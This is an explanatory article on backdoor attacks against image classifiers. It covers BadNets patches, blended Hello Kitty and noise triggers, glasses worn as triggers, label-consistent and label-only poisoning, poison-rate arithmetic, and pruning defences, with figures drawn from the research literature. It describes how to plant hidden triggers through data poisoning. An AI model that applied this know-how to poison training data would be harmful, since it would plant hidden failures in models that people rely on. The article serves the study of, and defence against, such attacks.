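# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers: BadNets, blended, label-consistent and signal triggers, and what later attacks took from them

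## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and how is it measured?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that makes the trained model give the answer an attacker wants when an image contains a certain pattern. The attacker chooses this pattern, called the trigger, beforehand, and it works more or less regardless of what else the image shows. On ordinary images, the model behaves as its owner expects. For example, a road-sign classifier might read ordinary stop signs correctly but read one with a yellow square stuck on it as a speed limit sign.

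Most of the vocabulary of backdoor research comes from four papers published between 2017 and 2019. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used a small patch as the trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) blended a pattern into the picture or had people wear a pair of glasses. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) removed the wrong labels that could give the earlier attacks away, and *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) added a weak ramp or wave to the whole image. Researchers still test defences against these attacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that they tested the patch and the blended pattern most often.

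### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function f with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes an image x and gives each possible class a probability, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Training starts from n images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and looks for the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

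The loss L increases as the model gives less probability to the label on the image. In practice, the training program takes a small random batch of images, finds a slight change to the parameters that would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. Turner and colleagues note that, with the usual loss functions, images the model gets wrong change the parameters more than images it already gets right. The formula has no term for the reason behind a label, so if a patch in the corner predicts "bird" as well as the bird does, parameters that rely on the patch also lower the loss.

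Most experiments use either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so each unit responds only to a small neighbourhood. Early layers pick up edges and spots of colour, and later layers combine them into shapes. ResNets, the most common choice in this literature, are convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. An operation called attention moves information between tokens, and one extra token collects the information that the final answer depends on (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*).

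Four sets of images come up again and again:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, ten classes with about 6,000 training images each.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, ten classes, with 50,000 images for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing.
- GTSRB: German traffic signs in 43 classes, with 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing.
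- ImageNet: more than a million photographs, usually in a version with 1,000 classes.

Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both small datasets, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet.

### Why ordinary test images miss it

The standard way to check a trained model is to test it on a held-out set of labelled images not used in training. The owner accepts the model if it classifies enough of them correctly. This works well for detecting unintended failures, because a model that has learned badly will do badly on new images from the same source.

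Testing on held-out images cannot reveal a rule that depends on a trigger, because those images do not carry the trigger. Two models that disagree on every image with the trigger but agree on every image without it would give identical answers on 10,000 ordinary test images, and on a million more. The attacker only has to pick a pattern that does not turn up by accident. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they put the trigger is dark in every untouched digit image.

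An owner who knew the trigger could add it to the test images and expose the backdoor in minutes. The attack therefore depends on keeping the trigger secret, and much of the work on defences amounts to guessing what it is.

### Two numbers

Write T(x) for the image x with the trigger applied, and t for the target label, the class the attacker wants triggered images to receive. A poisoned image is a training image that the attacker has altered, relabelled or both, and the poison rate p is the share of training images that are poisoned. Two probabilities over test images then describe the result:

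clean accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = P[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model labels correctly. To measure the attack success rate, the tester applies the trigger to test images from every class except the target and calculates the share that the model labels as the target class. Images from the target class are excluded because the model should give them that label anyway. With ten equally sized classes, including them would give a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor a success rate of 10%.

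Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together. If bird is the target class, a model that labels every image "bird" has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%, so nobody would deploy it. Similarly, a defence can stop the trigger from working by damaging the model so badly that it also fails on clean images. Yet Abad and colleagues found that many defence papers don't report clean accuracy. At AI conferences, about 65% of defence papers reported attack success but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

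Even without a backdoor, the success rate is also above zero, by an amount that depends on the classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a network on correct CIFAR-10 labels and then tested it with a trigger that was not in its training data. The network classified 0.1% of the trucks as deer, but 6.1% of the dogs as cats, because it confuses dogs with cats even without the trigger. A measured success rate of 10% would therefore be almost entirely due to the backdoor for trucks and deer, but mostly due to ordinary error for dogs and cats.

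Papers do not always average over the same images. Dey and Islam count only one source class at a time. For traffic signs, Barni and colleagues averaged over the seven of fifteen possible classes on which their attack worked best, so their figures will look better than they would under the formula above.

### Right labels and wrong labels

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and relabels them as the target class, so a person who opens the files might see a truck labelled "bird". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as pictures of birds, and every poisoned image keeps a label that looks right to a person. Turner and colleagues call their version label-consistent.

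That definition depends on a human judging whether the label fits the image. Others, including Karayalçin and colleagues, call an attack clean-label if the attacker leaves the original label unchanged. The two definitions usually agree, but if an attacker distorts a bird until it looks like a frog and keeps the label "bird", the attack meets only the second definition, because a person would reject the image as mislabeled.

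### What the attacker controls

An attacker who trains the model on the user's behalf has the most power. Because training is expensive, a user may send a network design and a training set to a company and receive finished weights. Gu and colleagues allow this attacker to add images, choose their labels, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the weights by hand. The user still chooses the architecture and keeps the held-out images private.

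A contributor can only add material to the training set, while somebody else chooses, trains and tests the network. How much the contributor knows varies between papers. Chen and colleagues assume an insider on a data-collection team who slips in a few dozen images without knowing the network or the rest of the data. Turner and colleagues assume the contributor knows the architecture and the training procedure in full. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, tried several levels of knowledge, down to almost none.

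Some contributors control only the labels. FLIP, the attack that Dey and Islam study, works within this limit. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data, then searches for wrong labels on the clean images that will make a new model follow the same path during training. Changing 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels made the model assign 99.7% of triggered images from the source class to the attacker's class. The trigger never appears in the victim's training set, so FLIP fits neither the dirty-label nor the clean-label description.

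In the third position, the attacker publishes a pretrained model. They control the original training but not what users do with the model after downloading it. Users typically keep the early layers and retrain the last ones on new images with new classes, so the backdoor has to survive retraining, and the original target label may no longer exist. Gu and colleagues therefore require only that the trigger change the new model's answer. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the problem, in which cost leads most users to build on pretrained encoders (general networks that turn images into feature vectors) of uncertain origin. An honest publisher can also release a backdoored model after collecting images that someone else poisoned on the web.

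An attack designed for an attacker in one position can also be used from another. Gu and colleagues described attackers who train or publish the model, but *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test suite with 20 attacks and 32 defences, classes their patch attack as data poisoning, because it usually requires only stamping and relabelling images. Whatever their position, attackers must also present the trigger to the finished model. For this reason, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) singles out backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

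### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a normally trained model misclassifies it. The attacker does not tamper with anything before deployment, so they have to search for a change that works on the existing model. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the pattern freely, and training makes the model respond to it.

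Backdoor triggers and adversarial examples are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition. Researchers have found single perturbations that fool a model on many different images, and even fool several architectures. Such a perturbation looks a lot like a trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues mention a view that if adversarial examples exploit superficial correlations in the training data, a trigger is a special case in which someone put the correlation there on purpose. The two still differ in whether someone tampered with the model or its training. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were solved, because a network is supposed to detect properties of the input and respond to them.

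Older poisoning attacks aimed to make the whole model worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, so testing on held-out images tends to reveal it, even though the same test misses a backdoor. Availability poisoning works best on simple models. Turner and colleagues point out that a large network can memorise the bad examples and keep its accuracy on everything else. Targeted poisoning, which falls between availability poisoning and backdoor attacks, makes a model fail on a few particular test images without any trigger.

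### Six per cent or 0.6 per cent

Papers report "the poisoning rate" as a share of either the target class or the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class, so an attacker who poisons 300 images, all from the target class, has poisoned 6% of that class and 0.6% of the training set. Turner and colleagues use the class share for their own attack and the share of the whole set when they reproduce the patch attack in an appendix, so 75 images appear in the same paper as both 1.5% and 0.15%.

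The choice of denominator for the poisoning rate partly follows from which images the attacker can use. A dirty-label attacker can draw images from any class, so the natural denominator is the whole training set, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses for both kinds of attack. A clean-label attacker can only use the target class, and *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) divides by that class alone. *NT-ML* (2025) divides the number of poisoned images by the total number of clean and poisoned images. At low rates this is almost the same as dividing by the original training set, but the gap grows with the rate. Gu and colleagues add stamped copies and keep the originals, so at their p of 10% the poisoned images make up 9.1% of the enlarged set, and at 100% they would make up half.

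A poisoning rate can be a share of one class or of the whole training set, and mixing the two can change a conclusion. Barni and colleagues poisoned 20 to 40% of one digit class in MNIST, compared this with the 1 to 4% that Liao and colleagues needed with wrong labels, and concluded that an attack without wrong labels requires an order of magnitude more poison. But the figure from Liao and colleagues is a share of the whole set. Measured that way, the MNIST attack used roughly 2 to 4%, so the order-of-magnitude difference disappears. Conversely, one of the attacks by Liao and colleagues injected 6,000 images, which was only 2.8% of their enlarged traffic-sign set but more than the average class in that set contained. The two teams also used different images, networks and triggers, so their percentages can't show whether an attack with correct labels needs more poison.

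A clean-label attack that poisons only the target class can't poison a larger share of the data than that class makes up. The poisoning rates Abad and colleagues encountered most often were 1% and 5% of the whole data set. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, or half the target class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, an entire class is only 1% of the data. On ImageNet, a class is about 0.1%, and Abad and colleagues ran out of images to poison when they tried a clean-label attack at the same rates as the other attacks.

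## What did BadNets show with a small patch?

Gu and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which a normally trained digit classifier runs beside a second network that only detects the trigger. A final merging layer combines their outputs, giving the classifier's answer unless the detector finds the trigger, in which case it gives the attacker's. For an attack that changes every digit to a different one, they imagine two copies of the classifier, one with its labels shuffled, and a detector whose output determines which copy is used.

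This design would work, but the user chose the architecture and would notice an extra network in the returned file, so the attacker can only change the weights. Gu and colleagues therefore ask whether the original network, with the same layers and number of units, can behave the same way as this larger design if it has the right weights.

A backdoor hidden in the weights can work about as well as one built into the architecture. In BadNets, the attacker could not change the architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) later allowed this and compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. The attacker trained 50 models with each method and kept the best one. The architectural backdoor cut accuracy on triggered images to 10.0% and the BadNets method cut it to 10.1%, both about the same as guessing among ten classes.

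### The procedure

To find the weights, Gu and colleagues change the training data and let training do the rest:

1. Choose a trigger and a rule for the labels, such as "a 1 with the trigger is a 5".
2. Pick a random share p of the training images.
3. Copy these images, stamp the trigger on the copies and label the copies according to the rule. The originals stay in the training set with their correct labels.
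4. Retrain the network on the enlarged set.

Because the original images stay in the training set, it contains pairs of images that differ only in the trigger and the label. The network can fit both images in a pair only by using the trigger.

The attacker also ran the training. In some of the digit experiments, the training error did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed the step size and batch size. They consider this fair because their attacker is the company that trains the model. But we can't tell from the digit results alone whether an attacker who could only contribute images would have succeeded.

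### Handwritten digits

The digit classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, where each unit receives every output of the previous layer. Trained on clean data, it classified 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner of the image.

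In the single-target attack, the attacker wants the network to misread one digit as one other digit when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the honest network. On triggered images, they counted any answer other than the attacker's as an error, and the highest error was 0.09%, for ones that should become fives. The standard MNIST test set has 1,135 ones, so 0.09% is a single image. The triggered-image errors cover only the digit the attacker wanted misread, so the result for ones doesn't show how that network would read a seven with the pixel.

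The all-to-all attack trained the network to read every digit with the trigger as the next one up, with nines becoming zeros. The backdoored network's average error was 0.48% on clean images, slightly below the 0.50% of the network trained without the backdoor, and 0.56% on triggered images.

The all-to-all attack is a better test of the thought experiment, because a network can't carry it out by simply leaning towards certain answers when it detects the pixel. Suppose the pixel only added a fixed amount cₖ to the network's score for each digit k. A zero normally gets its highest score for "0", so to turn it into a one, the pixel would have to add more to "1" than to "0". The same goes for every other step, which gives

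c₀ < c₁ < c₂ < … < c₉ < c₀

and this is impossible. The network therefore has to combine the pixel with the digit it has read, as the assembly of three networks would. The errors fit this loosely. Nines were the hardest digit for the honest network, and they were also the hardest for the backdoored one, with an error of 0.99% both with and without the trigger. Twos fit less well, since their error rose from 0.29% to 0.78% when the trigger was present.

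The trigger was very easy to detect, however. Because the corner is always dark in untouched digits, one of the 784 input pixels is enough to separate triggered images from clean ones perfectly. That pixel never moves, and nothing covers it. A photograph has no pixel like this, so the near-perfect results on digits are weak evidence of how well a patch would work on photographs.

Gu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison, with triggered images making up 10%, 33% or 50% of the training data. More poison lowered the error on triggered images and raised it on clean ones. They concluded that 10%, the smallest share they tried, was enough, though on MNIST that is still roughly 6,000 images.

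### Stickers on road signs

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used photographs of US roads taken from a car. Their network, Faster R-CNN, has one part that extracts features from the whole picture, another that proposes boxes that might contain an object, and a classifier that decides what is in each box. The data set had 8,612 images with a box and a label for every sign, and the classifier sorted the signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings.

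The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them onto the training images digitally, using the bounding box around each sign to position and scale the trigger, but they could not match the sign's angle. So the trigger appeared in many places and at many sizes, unlike the pixel in the corner of the digit images.

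In the single-target attack, a stop sign with the sticker should be read as a speed limit. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Network | Clean stop signs | Clean speed limits | Clean warnings | Clean average | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | not measured |
| Yellow square | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
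| Flower | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 93.7 |

The attack worked on 90 to 94% of stop signs. Gu and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images as comparable to that of a network without a backdoor, which is true for the yellow square and the flower. But accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell in all three backdoored networks, by 3.6 percentage points with the flower, 5.4 with the yellow square and 12 with the bomb, and most of this drop does not show up in the average.

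Speed limits were the target class, so the fall in accuracy might have revealed the attack. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) mentions another team's proposal to detect backdoors by looking for a target class with unusually low accuracy. But an owner who paid someone else to train the model may not have a clean network to compare it with, and some classes are harder to classify even without a backdoor.

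Gu and colleagues also trained networks to give a random wrong answer whenever the sticker was present. When the sticker was a yellow square, accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the sticker. The sticker also lowered the accuracy of a network trained without the backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so a small part of the effect comes from covering some of the sign. Guessing among the three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the backdoored network must still recognise the sign to avoid the right answer so consistently.

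Liu and colleagues, a team from the same university that included two of the BadNets researchers, repeated the random-answer attack and got a similar result. They took 6,889 training images, added a copy of each with the sticker and a random wrong label, and got 85% accuracy on clean signs. The sticker removed 99.2% of that accuracy. Half of the enlarged training set was poisoned. A company that runs the training could easily poison that much of the data, but it would be hard for anyone else.

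Finally, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, although the stickers in its training images had all been added digitally. One photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that the trigger can work as a physical object.

### A patch in the wrong place

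Some backdoored networks would probably have failed the Post-it test. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a black and grey square, 3 by 3 pixels, always in the same corner. With the square in the same place at test time, the attack success rate was 100%. It fell below 50% when they moved the square by two or three pixels, and to about 1% when they mirrored the whole image. They also printed some of the triggered images and photographed the prints, and the attack failed on the photographs.

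These networks had learned to respond to the square mostly when it was in the same corner. When Li and colleagues randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned images during training, the backdoor also worked on mirrored images and on the photographed prints. The road sign stickers varied in size and position from the start, which may be why the Post-it note worked.

Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the patch's grey pixels, which originally had a value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The success rate dropped sharply when they made the pixels darker, but barely changed when they made them brighter. The trigger seems to work as long as the pixels are bright enough, whatever their exact shade.

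In tests by Wu and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with a patch in the top left corner responded to a patch in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. This may be partly because training programs often mirror images left to right at random, which would move the patch to the other top corner but never to the bottom. Mirroring can't be the full explanation, because the effect disappeared on CIFAR-100.

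### Inside the network

Gu and colleagues then looked for the backdoor inside their networks. They displayed the digit classifier's first-layer filters as images and found some that appeared to detect only the trigger. They found such filters for both the single-pixel trigger and the pattern trigger.

They found no such filters in the road sign network. They attribute this to the stickers appearing at many sizes and angles, which no single small filter can match. The network may instead use several layers to detect the stickers, as it does for other complex shapes.

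To check the later layers, Gu and colleagues took the network trained to give random wrong answers and measured the average response of each neuron in its last convolutional layer to clean images and to images with the sticker. They then subtracted one set of averages from the other. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, while the rest responded about equally to both kinds of image.

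The difference in averages shows that these neurons respond to the sticker, but not that the wrong answers depend on them, since a neuron can respond to something without affecting the output. Gu and colleagues found some evidence of that dependence. When they multiplied the weights leading into these neurons and then retrained the network on Swedish signs, the backdoor in the retrained network was stronger.

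Removing neurons gives more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues ran clean images through their backdoored sign network, then deleted neurons from the last convolutional layer one by one, starting with those least active on average. They stopped once accuracy on clean images had fallen by about 4%. The attack success rate had dropped from 98% to 35%. Any wrong answer counts as a success in this attack, so some of the remaining 35% could be ordinary mistakes. In a face recognition network with a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, the same method reduced the success rate from 99% to 0%. The backdoors in these two networks depended on neurons that clean images barely activate.

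A backdoor doesn't have to depend on neurons that are quiet on clean images. It can also work by making ordinary neurons respond more strongly than usual, or by suppressing them. Liu and colleagues designed an attack in which the attacker trains the network on clean data, deletes the quiet neurons, trains the remaining network on poisoned data, and then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys. In the traffic-sign network, this confined both the normal behaviour and the backdoor to about 3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time, and deleting the quiet neurons no longer removed it because they were only decoys.

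Separate trigger neurons are one form a backdoor can take, and apparently the form that plain BadNets training produced in these networks. Gu and colleagues examined the filters and neurons only after training, so their pictures don't show when or why the trigger detector formed. Their attacker also used a lot of poisoned data and could adjust the training settings. A network might have needed those conditions to learn the trigger, or it might have learned it just as well with much less poisoned data and no changes to the settings.

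### Seventy-five images

Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. They stamped a black and white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of some training images, gave those images the label of the target class, and trained a standard ResNet without adjusting the network or the training procedure to help the attack. About 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to make the attack very effective.

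The network learned the rule even though the trigger rarely appeared during training. Turner and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 50 images in each batch, so the network went through the 50,000 training images about 100 times. With 75 poisoned images, only about one batch in 13 would contain the trigger, usually on a single image.

This doesn't contradict the original experiments, where 10% was the smallest amount of poison Gu and colleagues tried. As Turner and colleagues point out, the original work assumed that the attacker trains the model, and such an attacker has little reason to limit the number of poisoned images. An attacker who can only contribute data has little chance of getting thousands of mislabelled pictures into a data set unnoticed, but 75 among 50,000 is much more plausible. The reproduction also removes the doubt about training settings, at least for this network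 and this data set.

Poisoning more images doesn't guarantee a stronger attack when the set-ups differ. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set (about 5,000 images) with a BadNets patch and measured an attack success rate of 95.0% and a clean accuracy of 91.3%. Li and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on the same data set with other networks and a different patch.

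Data augmentation is one likely reason for such differences. The training program randomly crops, mirrors or otherwise changes the images to keep the network from memorising them, and this can cut off or move a small patch. When Turner and colleagues added random crops and mirroring to the training for their label-consistent attack, a patch in one corner became almost useless, but copies of it in all four corners worked better than before. Wu and colleagues found that networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. In some of their BadNets runs, however, the network learned the patch more slowly than the clean images, though the attack success rate still ended up high. They suspect that the patch is too small to survive augmentation reliably.

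The training set-up also affects how hard the backdoor is to remove. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the downsides of backdoor defences, used the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 in two training set-ups, one with 5% poisoned data and the other with 10%. Retraining the finished model on clean images removed the backdoor from all 11 models in the 10% set-up, but from only one of the eight in the 5% set-up. The networks and training programs also differed, so the amount of poison alone can't explain the difference.

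## What did blended patterns and worn accessories add?

In 2017, two years before Turner and colleagues planted a patch-triggered backdoor with 75 images, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a few images to the training data, without seeing the network or the rest of the data. The outsourced trainer in BadNets can test the backdoor and try again before handing over the model. An attacker who only contributes images gets one attempt and can't check the result, but the poisoned images stay in the data set and can affect any network the victim later trains on it.

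Chen and colleagues considered a face recognition system that opens doors in an office. If the target label is an employee with access to most rooms, anyone who can show the trigger to the camera gets the same access. Their images came from YouTube Aligned Faces, a collection of video frames cropped to the face. After removing people with fewer than 100 images, they had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They used one part for training, a second for making poisoned images and a third for testing, with ten test images per person.

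The victim's network was DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network trained from scratch on images of 47 by 55 pixels. When the training data contained no poison, its accuracy on clean images was 97.83%. An answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 85%, because a door lock should reject a face when the match is uncertain. This threshold also applied to the attack, so a triggered image that got the target label with 80% probability counted as a failed attack.

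### One photograph as the trigger

In the simplest attack, the trigger is an entire photograph, for example one of the attacker. The attacker makes five copies, adds a random number between −5 and 5 to each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 255), and puts the copies in the training set under the target's name. In all ten of Chen and colleagues' trials, the trained network gave the target label to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies, with almost 100% confidence. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

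Five poisoned images out of 600,000 is very few, but the backdoor is easy to learn because the noise barely changes the photograph, so the test images are nearly identical to the poisoned ones. A camera at a door would take a new picture, with different light and a different expression. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 photographs of their own and again got 100% success, but this doesn't show whether a second photograph of the same person would work. The attack is also closer to targeted poisoning than to a typical backdoor, because it covers one photograph and its near copies instead of any image with a certain pattern.

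### Blending a pattern into the picture

For a trigger that works on any face, Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern into the whole image:

image′ = a × pattern + (1 − a) × image

The blend ratio a is the weight of the pattern. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the pattern's value at the same place is 250. With a = 0.2, the new value is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. With a = 0.02, it is 5 + 98 = 103, which is hard to tell from 100.

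Blending changes each pixel by a × (pattern − image), where a is the blend ratio. A pixel that already matches the pattern stays the same, and no pixel can change by more than 255a, which is 51 levels at a ratio of 0.2 and about 5 at 0.02. A blended pattern changes almost every pixel slightly, whereas a patch completely replaces a few. Random cropping during training can cut off a patch in the corner but would remove only part of a blended pattern.

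They tried two patterns, a cartoon image of Hello Kitty and random noise with each pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 255. They made the poison by blending the pattern into faces from many different people and labelling all of them as the target, so this is a dirty-label attack.

### Faint in training, strong at test

The blend ratio can differ between training and test time. The attacker wants the pattern to be faint in the training images because somebody may look through them. At test time, the attacker mainly wants the attack to work, and a stronger pattern makes that more likely. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) use this idea for a different purpose in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, and credit Chen and colleagues as its earliest source.

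Arithmetic partly explains why a network trained on a faint pattern responds to a stronger one. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values. For a blended image, this sum is (1 − a) times the sum for the photograph plus a times the sum for the pattern. Raising a from 0.02 to 0.2 makes the pattern's contribution ten times larger, while the photograph's contribution shrinks by less than a fifth. Later layers are not linear, so this alone doesn't guarantee that the attack gets stronger. But in every setting Chen and colleagues tried, a higher test ratio gave a higher success rate, and the networks always gave the target label to the pattern on its own (a = 1).

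These are their results for the smallest and largest amounts of poison in the blending experiments. The last four columns are percentages:

| Pattern | Blend ratio in training | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Success at test ratio 0.1 | Success at test ratio 0.2 | Success at test ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 97.26 | 37.26 | 83.00 | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 95.59 | 94.01 | 99.92 | not reported |
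| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 97.73 | 24.20 | 75.44 | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 1,154 | 97.22 | 94.19 | 99.99 | not reported |
| Random | 0.1 | 115 | 97.81 | 3.38 | 38.48 | 68.88 |
| Random | 0.1 | 1,154 | 96.91 | 44.90 | 95.63 | 100 |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 97.82 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
| Random | 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.72 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

With 115 poisoned images and a training ratio of 0.2, the random pattern succeeded 1.83% of the time at a test ratio of 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5. To make the attack reliable, the attacker therefore needed a much stronger pattern at test time than in training.

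A stronger pattern in training doesn't always help. At a test ratio of 0.1, the random pattern worked better after training at 0.1 than after training at 0.2, for all four amounts of poison tested. A network that has only seen the pattern at 0.2 can fit its training data without responding to anything fainter. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, derive a similar effect in theory, where success at a fixed test strength peaks at some training strength and then falls.

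Hello Kitty needed a much lower ratio. With the pattern blended into 115 training images at 0.02, the attack succeeded 83.00% of the time at a test ratio of 0.2. Chen and colleagues point out that the random pattern is harder to see at the same ratio. At 0.2, Hello Kitty looks like a watermark on the face, while the random pattern is still difficult to notice. The difference in visibility matters less in the training images, where Hello Kitty at 0.02 changes no pixel by more than about five levels, than at test time, when the attacker has to use a higher ratio.

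Chen and colleagues judged visibility by looking at the images themselves. People who know what to look for may be harder to fool. *WaNet* (2021), a later attack that bends the image slightly, was tested on people who had first learned how the attacks worked and then tried to spot altered traffic signs. It fooled them 28% of the time, four times as often as the best earlier attack in the comparison. Wu and colleagues class the blended pattern as an invisible trigger, but its visibility depends on the pattern and the blend ratio. For example, the blended attack in *BaDExpert* (2023) uses Hello Kitty at a ratio of 0.2, which Chen and colleagues found easy to see.

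### How little poison is 115 images?

The 115 poisoned images are about 0.02% of the whole data set, while the lowest poison rate in the main tests by Wu and colleagues was 0.1%. But the data set has 1,283 classes, one for each person, with an average of only about 470 images. Adding 115 poisoned images to a class of that size makes about a fifth of it poison. In the reproduction of BadNets with 75 images, the poison was equal to only about 1.5% of the target class.

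The network also saw each poisoned image many times. Chen and colleagues balanced the classes by drawing 90 images per person in each of 450 passes through the data. If they drew the poisoned images along with the target's real ones, roughly 20 of the target's 90 images were poisoned in each pass. The network would then have seen poisoned images about 9,000 times in total, compared with about 7,500 in the reproduction of BadNets. By this measure, the two attacks used similar amounts of poison.

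With so many classes, you also can't tell from overall clean accuracy whether the network still recognised the target. Only ten of the 12,830 test images show the target, so the network could fail on all ten and lose less than 0.1 percentage points. At 1,154 images, the poison would outnumber an average person's own images by more than two to one.

Clean accuracy did fall noticeably in one case, to 95.59% with 1,154 Hello Kitty images at a blend ratio of 0.02. That is nearly 290 more errors than without poison, so most of the extra errors must involve people other than the target. A likely reason is that the pattern is so faint that the poisoned images look almost exactly like mislabeled photographs of other people. The random pattern at 0.2 is easier for the network to separate from a clean face, and the same amount of poison barely reduced accuracy.

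### Glasses

Blending a pattern into the whole image requires the attacker to edit the picture after the camera takes it. Someone standing at a door usually can't do that, but they can put on glasses. Chen and colleagues therefore pasted pictures of glasses onto faces, replacing the pixels the glasses covered and leaving the rest unchanged. They used purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses, each in several sizes.

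With medium-sized glasses of either kind, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%, while clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) later used the same face dataset with 500 poisoned images, each with a trigger pasted on, and reported an average success rate of 99.19%.

A third version combined the two ideas. Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the training images at a ratio of 0.2, changing only the area inside their outline, and used fully opaque glasses at test time. This makes the poison hard to notice, and the attacker can still trigger the backdoor by wearing the glasses. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were again enough for a success rate above 90%. Large black frames reached 7.25% with the same number, and medium black frames reached 22.13%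 with 115. The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images as the sunglasses, but with 577 images every pair tested had a success rate above 90%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because sunglasses cover more of the face around the eyes, which gives the network more changed pixels to learn from. Other work offers some support for this. In one setting, Abad and colleagues got a high success rate with a patch 8% of the size of the image, but less than 20% with a patch half that size.

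But area can't be the whole explanation, because medium-sized opaque black frames worked with 57 images, and making them faint didn't change the area they covered. The total change to the image, which depends on both area and contrast, fits the results better. Colour may also matter. Faint black lines around the eyes look a bit like eyebrows, shadows or ordinary glasses, while very few people have a purple area there. The two pairs differ in both shape and colour, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

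The trigger's position also matters. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues found in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) that earrings made a poor trigger because they hang beside the face, while small tattoos on the face worked well.

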